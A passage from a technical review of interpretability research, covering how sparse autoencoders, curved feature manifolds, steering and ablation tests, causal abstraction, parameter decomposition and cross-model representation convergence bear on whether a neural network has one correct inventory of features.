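Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekday representations they studied formed separate clusters, with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representation moved towards Sunday for the early phrase and towards Tuesday for the late one, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also found a circle in the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B. When the model answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

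Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as a continuous ring. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day's average and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, which may be why earlier experiments at late layers had suggested a continuous ring.

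They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- Time of day moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but an equal push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
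- Uncertainty ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") moved activations inwards, towards the centre, and not around the circle.
- In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that common shift, seven clusters remained.

Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, and Gupta and colleagues aren't sure that low sensitivity always marks places that real activations occupy. But the other tests support the same conclusion. For weekdays, seven is a better count than six or twelve, provided the inventory also records their order. We can infer little from this about colour or temperature, because the week has only seven days to begin with.

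### Counting characters on a curve

The number of characters in a line of text takes many more values. A language model needs this count to predict line breaks in text of fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts them. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

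Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million tracked the count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widened as the count rose. For most counts, two latents were active, as in the six-direction example. Together the ten rebuilt the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

A curve is a compromise between placing all the values on a straight line and giving each value its own perpendicular direction. On a line, 150 distinguishable values would need either very long activations or very small gaps between values, while 150 perpendicular directions would use a large share of the layer's dimensions.

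The curve also makes a useful calculation possible. The model represents the line's width on a second curve, and to predict a break it has to compare the two. It does this with attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens and use dot products to choose which ones. Here is a simplified version. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and width k at 2k degrees, then rotate the counts by 10 degrees. The dot product is now

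cos(2k − 2i − 10°)

The dot product is largest when k − i = 5, so it peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If each quantity were only a strength along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with the count and have no peak near the end of the line. The real model uses several heads with different offsets, because a single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

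To test this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of an activation with its average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting that part substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The computation can be accurately described either as many latents exciting and inhibiting one another or as one curve rotating relative to another. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complexity of stopping at the first description. But they found it hard to arrive at the second directly, and used the latents to work out what to look for.

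Their tiling was also less arbitrary than the rotated circle suggests. Dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges, and the researchers call this division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line determines where the ranges fall, whereas a circle has no starting point. But the division wasn't unique, because three latents covered roughly the same stretch, from 20 to 45 characters, and differed in how they responded to line width. The dictionaries also came from the same kind of training, which may favour the same ranges each time.

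### Capturing a shape or cutting it up

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked what an SAE should do with a curved concept. They model an activation as the sum of one point from each of a few shapes, or manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every shape is a straight ray.

In their terms, an SAE captures a shape if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have no more latents than the shape's subspace has dimensions, so at most two for a circle and three for a sphere. An SAE tiles the shape if different latents cover different regions. In one form of tiling, called shattering, the sets of latents active in different regions barely overlap. In the other, called dilution, they overlap heavily, but no small group can reconstruct the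 whole shape.

Two latents, one along each axis, can reconstruct the circle of radius 1 exactly. If their strengths are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative, and the decoder's offset is (−1, −1), the output is (cos θ, sin θ). But their total strength averages 2, compared with 1.10 for the six-direction tiling, so a penalty on total strength favours splitting the circle among the six directions.

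Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder will capture a shape if the dictionary contains a suitable group, the error is low and the directions don't overlap much. For a circle, every cosine similarity in the dictionary must be below 1/3. Neighbours in the six-direction dictionary have a similarity of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The tests of these ideas used artificial data made from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each activation combined four shapes, and the TopK SAEs had 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active latents. With too few, they shattered the shapes, and with too many, they diluted them.

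They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour and year. For each concept, they picked the most useful latents one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so no compact group of latents had captured it. Individual latents covered overlapping patches of the shape. None of the SAEs had an entry for "year". Some latents fired on one year in every ten, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

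The different SAEs agreed only weakly on individual directions, but agreement was strong when Bhalla and colleagues compared how the SAEs' latents responded to inputs from a single shape. They suggest that dictionaries may change between runs because SAEs can tile the same shape in different but equivalent ways. This may also be one reason why subspaces recur across seeds when latents don't. But they also point out that any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. The agreement could come entirely from the activations, so it doesn't show that the SAEs have identified the shape as a unit.

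To find that unit, Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but latents covering distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, controlling for how often each one fires and for the influence of the other latents. In a small test with three latents from each of three known shapes, this method separated the shapes, but similarity of direction did not. When Bhalla and colleagues applied their method to a whole dictionary, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error in scientific writing. They still regard the method as a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

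### Each method's preferred shape

Tiling results partly from how an SAE decides which latents fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions built into several designs. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits a concept that such a boundary can separate from everything else. It can't isolate a moderate amount of something, because that takes two boundaries, one to exclude "none" and one to exclude "a lot". TopK latents compete to fire, which gives each one a region more like a wedge. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle, but its fixed number of active latents implies that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

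In experiments on artificial data and real activations, the SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions. These assumptions also affected how SAEs divided the space around Llama's weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues coloured that space by the most active latent and found that the TopK SAEs had divided it into wedges, while the ReLU SAEs, given the same activations, had divided it along flat boundaries.

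Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to allow for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the other SAEs missed. But in Bhalla and colleagues' tests on Llama, it explained only about 62% of the variance, while the standard designs explained at least 84%.

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), each dictionary entry is a block of several directions rather than a single direction, so one entry can represent a whole region of activation space. In a vision model, the block for faces placed noses and eyes in different regions. The recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions, but this is weak evidence by itself because a method built from blocks was likely to find multidimensional concepts. Stronger evidence is that all three versions of the method described the activations more compactly than methods based on single directions.

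### Whether shapes give a single inventory

If the circle counts as one entry, dictionaries A and B no longer disagree. They divide the same circle in different ways, and an inventory of shapes is compatible with both. This helps anyone who thinks a network has one correct inventory, since some of the disagreement between dictionaries may be of this kind.

Researchers must still decide which shapes make up a set of activations. Suppose the activations fill a regular hexagon, and each activation is the sum of one point from each shape. The shapes could be three line segments, or two triangles with one upside down. The same activations could therefore come from three one-dimensional concepts or two two-dimensional ones.

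*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proposes that concepts are regions and that activations are sums of points from these regions. If so, the final set of activations generally doesn't determine the original regions without strong extra assumptions. Other evidence might determine them. For example, points in the middle of the hexagon could be more common under one account than the other. The study also suggests that earlier layers hold the information needed to separate the parts.

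Engels and colleagues' definition is one such extra assumption, because it splits a shape wherever the parts are independent. But whether the parts are independent depends on the texts as well as the network. Latitude and longitude may be independent in a broad collection of texts, and would then count as two features. In a collection that mentions only towns along a curved coastline, no rotation of the axes would make them independent, so they would count as one feature.

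Researchers also have to choose coordinates. Some choices, such as where on a circle to put zero, don't affect the number of concepts counted, but others do. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix. A point on it can be specified by one number, the year, or by two, the decade and the last digit. A curve drawn through the years in order suggests one entry in the inventory, while the SAE latents suggest two.

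So treating a concept as a shape removes the choice of directions within it, but not the choice of how to divide activations into concepts. Studying how the network uses a shape could narrow that second choice, and looking at the shape alone can mislead. Llama's months form a circle too, but Goodfire found that the model adds six months to August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 back to February. It does this with separate circular representations of the numbers, not by moving halfway round the calendar circle. The model may still use the calendar circle to identify the month named in the prompt, which would fit Engels and colleagues' interventions.

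## Testing an inventory against what the network computes

Under the computational standard, the correct features are the ones the network uses. Llama represents the months in a circle, but someone who saw only that circle would guess wrongly how the model adds six months to August. A dictionary could reconstruct activations well and recur across seeds but still fail this standard.

### Ablation and steering

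Ablation removes a latent's contribution on an input where it fires, then lets the rest of the network run. If the output changes, the latent mattered for that output, but if it doesn't, the latent may be irrelevant or another part of the network may carry the same information. Ablating one latent at a time can also mislead when two latents cancel out. If one adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, removing either changes the score, but removing both doesn't.

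Steering strengthens a direction, or adds it where it was absent. If the output changes as expected, later layers can respond to that direction, but they may not do so on ordinary inputs.

A direction may carry information that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the first determines which language the model writes in. The second is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but its weight in every later layer is zero. A classifier trained on the activations could identify the language perfectly from the second coordinate, and an SAE would need that coordinate to reconstruct the activations accurately, but ablating it would not change the model's output.

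Steering can make such a direction look useful. Suppose the third coordinate is 0 on all real text, but later layers would produce French if it were positive. The direction halfway between the second and third coordinates, (0, 0.71, 0.71), tracks the language, with a dot product of 0.71 for French and −0.71 for English. Giving an English activation the French value along this direction adds 1 to the second and third coordinates, so the third becomes 1 and the model writes French. The direction passes the steering test even though the model never uses it on real text. Ablation would reveal the mistake here, because removing the direction from French text makes the third coordinate negative, which has no effect.

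Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute over this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Critics of one popular method warned that its interventions could activate dormant pathways like the third coordinate. Defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for controlling the model, but not for listing what the network uses.

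### Good labels for a random network

Running causal tests on millions of latents takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rely on automatic labels, scored by how well they predict where a latent fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* whether a high score depends on the network having learned anything.

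Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), while others had random embeddings too. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token in the trained model a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent representation.

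In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern. The scores separated the two better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. The test therefore seems less informative in larger models, where researchers most need it.

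Latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained networks than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network also performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE may describe this accurately. A good label therefore isn't evidence that training produced the latent, which fits what Gerasimov and colleagues saw in their random GPT-2.

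### Steering by the label

If a latent's label is correct, steering the latent should have the effect the label describes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that have about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some latents behaved as their labels suggested. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. But another latent, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" wherever they appeared. The model normally continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the researchers suppressed this latent. This is good evidence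 that the model uses the latent and that the label is wrong.

Other results were harder to explain. Strengthening a tennis latent by 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at 2. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at strengths of 2, 5 and 10. Five latents in one layer had labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. The latents did not consistently respond most strongly to the terms chosen for them, so the labels were a poor guide to how the latents differed.

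Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show that failures are easy to find, so we can't infer from them how common failures are. The comparisons also show one generated text for each strength. At strength 1, the tennis latent may have made tennis more likely without making it the most likely answer. A steering test can therefore pass or fail depending on the strength the researcher picks.

Ronge and colleagues also cite a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues report that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, how strongly a latent fired predicted the effect of ablating it much less accurately than an estimate based on its influence on the output. Labels are usually based on where a latent fires, so they rely on the less informative measure.

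### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if every label were right and every intervention worked, several explanations might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

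Researchers searched every circuit in a network, meaning every part that connects inputs to the output, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates fitted together consistently. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or more than 45,000 across all 85.

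The other search began with an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate steps. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that might represent the intermediate steps. To test a group, they replaced its values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

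A neuron that adds two inputs can be labelled either OR or AND. Its value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It computes OR if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is 0.5, and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Both labels fit, but each ignores a distinction the neuron makes, so "how many inputs are on" would be a better label. Some of the competing explanations may therefore come from requiring every variable to be a logic gate.

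The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These results may exaggerate the problem for language models. Training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. Also, a circuit that works when the rest of the network is removed need not be the part that the complete network relied on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since rejecting a completely different explanation for having one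 more node seems arbitrary.

### Causal abstraction

The second search is a version of causal abstraction, a general account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A mapping connects each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to some part of the network's activations. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the activations.

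Suppose a network receives four items and answers yes if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Given A, A, B, C, it finds that only the first pair matches and answers no. Replacing the first pair's result with the result from another input, whose first pair doesn't match, changes the algorithm's answer to yes, because neither pair now counts as matching. If the network works the same way, copying the corresponding part of its activation from the second input should also make it answer yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

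The researcher has to say which part of the activation corresponds to the variable. The simplest mapping assigns separate neurons to each variable. A linear mapping first rotates the axes, so a variable can occupy directions that involve several neurons. The definition also allows any reversible non-linear mapping, however complex.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the test almost uninformative. If a network performs a task, any algorithm that performs the same task fits it perfectly under some mapping, at least for swaps that use values produced by real inputs. The proof's most important assumptions about the network are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.

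Because each input leaves a distinct activation, a complicated mapping can recover the input and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can supply an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about physical objects, which seem to implement almost any computation if we are free to choose the mapping.

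Sutter and colleagues found that mappings of this kind can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear mappings fitted this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. (Their theorem assumes that the network can do it, so this result goes further than the proof.)

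### What restrictions restore

Limiting the mapping to rotations made the test more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear mappings were nearly perfectly accurate only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Non-linear mappings were nearly perfectly accurate throughout training. On the task with two pairs, linear mappings fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network kept the variables. With non-linear mappings, this difference between layers disappeared.

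But a researcher who allows only linear mappings assumes that features are linear, so the test can't show whether they are. For example, a rotation could isolate the plane that contains a circle of weekdays, but couldn't separate the angle around the circle from the distance to the centre. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations in the name task, but say they can't justify this formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

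Researchers can also restrict the mapping by requiring it to work on unfamiliar inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear mapping failed, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for all of them. The same kind of mapping did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to be different enough to reveal memorisation. This requirement doesn't assume that features are linear, but researchers still have to decide how far an explanation should generalise.

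### Two readings of group multiplication

Competing explanations can also be parts of one better explanation. In the best-studied case, a network with one hidden layer learns to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

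Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, interpreted such networks using representation theory, which represents the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. In their interpretation, the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product.

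Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that divide permutations into sets called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5. For one such neuron, each input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its coset. Five of the 25 possible pairs of values add up to zero, and these are the pairs for which the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish negative sums from zero sums. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each choice of starting and finishing position, and together they identify every permutation.

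Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with causal interventions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been working as that account describes, and the results still seemed to support it. An intervention can refute an explanation, but these results were only weak evidence for the coset account.

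Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which an explanation has to help prove how accurate the network is. They used the explanation to build an idealised network. For each pair of inputs, they then calculated a lower limit on how far the correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer in the idealised network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the first limit is larger than the second, the real network must also answer that pair correctly. A good explanation must match the network closely and also let the proof take less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs.

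The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for each of 100 networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation by itself. Their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, and checking it took about a third as long as trying every pair. Its guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

Wu and colleagues' explanation combines the two earlier ones. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. For permutations of five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The way a neuron's weights depend on an input fits this description exactly when it has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed. Neither property alone determines how the neurons work together.

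The combined account also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled researchers. A complete circuit uses one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors. The first set needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

This is encouraging for the view that a network has one correct inventory, because two accounts that seemed incompatible had each described part of the same structure. Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. In many of the networks where their own proof failed, they found neurons that didn't fit their explanation. The task also has a complete mathematical description, unlike predicting text.

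### Decomposing weights instead of activations

All these tests start with a candidate explanation and check whether the network uses it. Parameter decomposition instead searches the network's weights for units and makes the causal test part of the search. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* argues that if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

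*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, which divided a whole network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation the approach needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

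Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activation with a vector v, then multiplies a second vector, u, by the result. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the activation (3, 4) gives a dot product of 3 and an output of (0, 6). For the activation (0, 4), the output is (0, 0) because the activation has no component along v.

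An SAE's inventory lists things an activation might contain, such as "this text is in French", while an inventory of subcomponents lists small operations on the activation. The unread coordinate in the French example would get no entry in the second inventory, since no weights act on it. In the language model, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens. The pair works across several attention heads, so treating each head as a unit would split this operation into pieces.

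The decomposition is trained so that each input needs as few subcomponents as possible, and so that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The second requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose the method divided one operation into many specialised versions and marked only one as necessary for each input. Turning some of the others back on would make the output too large and push it in the wrong direction, so the decomposition would fail the requirement. Training tests random combinations and searches for the ones that change the output most.

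The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available number from half to four times this size, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in step with dictionary size. Dictionary size is one of the clearest ways a researcher's choice affects an SAE's inventory, but the equivalent choice in this method had little effect on the number of subcomponents in use.

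The decomposition is still approximate. With just the necessary subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The model's outputs are moderately close to the original's after a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but not after a 160-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, so it is unclear how much resistance an accurate decomposition should have.

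Researchers also choose how to measure simplicity and how much weight to give each of the five parts of the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their choices are the best ones, and they saw signs that some subcomponents combined two unrelated operations. A stable number of subcomponents doesn't by itself show that the same ones appear each time. Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add that this assumes networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms.

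## Whether separately trained networks share the same features

Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models and took this as a sign that models really are made of features. The comparisons between seeds involved retraining only the SAE, but other researchers have compared networks that were trained separately, with different seeds, architectures or data.

It is easy to confuse the claim that a particular network has a determinate inventory with the claim that all good networks have the same inventory, but either could be true without the other.

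Two programs that compute XOR by different algorithms can each have definite intermediate variables but share none of them. Similarly, Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks that combine permutations all used matrices from the same family, but which of these matrices a given network learned was largely arbitrary.

An exact copy of a network agrees with the original, but we can't use that agreement to decide how to divide up the activations of either one. If six directions and a rotated version of them describe a circle in the original's activations equally well, they also describe the copy's circle equally well.

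Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, states the usual inference that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. But the world may contain more real patterns than any one network needs, so two networks could discover different ones. Convergence is still some evidence for discovery, since arbitrary choices would rarely match by accident. They could match for other reasons, though, such as shared training data or a shared method of looking for features.

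### Matching latents across language models

Researchers can't directly compare the dictionary directions of two networks. Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even networks of equal width may represent the same feature along different axes.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this problem in two steps. First, they ran both models on the same text and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. Then they checked whether the paired latents were arranged similarly in the two spaces. One measure, SVCCA, finds linear transformations that align the two sets of directions as closely as possible,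 then averages the resulting correlations. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculates the distances between latents in each space and correlates the two sets of distances.

For a middle layer of each Gemma 2 model, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired latents at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the low RSA score means that distances between latents agreed only weakly. Latents about a single subject sometimes agreed more. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of latents about emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. For latents about countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the score was 0.39, not clearly better than the 0.17 from shuffling.

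These scores typically cover only about 20% of the latent pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Since they filtered pairs by what the latents respond to, not by their directions, the similar geometry is a real finding about the pairs that passed, but it can't be assumed for the other 80%. Some of those latents may represent things the second network doesn't, while others may be missing only from its SAE, since many latents fail to match even between two SAEs for one network.

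The models were also closely related. The pairing method works only when both models split text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons between model families. Lan and colleagues say they don't measure how well models capture "true features".

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues made a bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and a good enough network can infer the structure of the world that produced them.

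Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the nearest activations in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the nearest activations in a language model. The score is the proportion of the ten images whose captions are among the ten nearest captions, so three matches give a score of 0.3. Random neighbours would score about 0.01. More capable language models had higher scores.

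Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million images and captions to draw neighbours from, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

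Koepke and colleagues use pictures of cars to explain why the models' agreement score falls as the collection grows. In a small collection, both models may match a car with some other car because nothing closer is available. With millions of examples, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

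Larger networks can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated sets of vectors, and this score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

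To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that these no longer belonged to the images, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. A real score s above the threshold becomes

(s − t) / (1 − t)

and anything below it becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, a score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

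Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

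*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers connected all 1,024 points in each space using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links the two spaces shared. This number also rose with capability after the correction. They then gave each shared link less credit the more its relative length differed between the two spaces. Under one version of the rule, a 10% difference reduced a link's credit by about 60%, and the total fell to 35% of its original value. A stricter rule necessarily lowered the total, but it also reduced larger models' advantage over smaller ones.

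Koepke and colleagues reported that the original trend levels off for recent language models. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues showed in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that much of this leveling off depends on the captions. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with agreement.

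Better captions also raised the proportion of shared neighbours above 0.3. That is higher than for CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with text, but lower than the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind of data. Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 examples, so they did not answer the objection that agreement on fine detail disappears in larger collections.

All these tests compare how networks arrange inputs, not their features. The distance between two activations is the same whichever dictionary we use to describe them. A perfect score would therefore show that two networks arrange their inputs identically, but not which list of features is correct for either network.

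### Agreement where demands overlap

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) predicts partial agreement between separately trained networks. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but it can't see red. The hypothesis is that what a system represents depends on its senses, surroundings, resources and tasks. For a neural network, the equivalents are its training data, architecture and objective. Two systems should agree to the extent that these factors overlap.

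The disagreement with the Platonic view is mostly about how to interpret differences between networks. If there is one best representation of the world, a network that deviates from it has made an error or hasn't finished learning. Bosch and colleagues think many differences are adaptations. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours need different image features, and neither is a worse model of the world. They accept that some features may be universal. For example, vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal that a solid object is in the way. But they would explain such features by a demand that all these systems share.

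They also point out that image networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that networks with different random starting weights end up different. The second observation only weakly supports their view. Networks that differ only in starting weights share the same data, architecture and objective, so the hypothesis gives no reason for them to end up different. Either the differences are noise, as the Platonic view suggests, or several solutions meet the same demands equally well.

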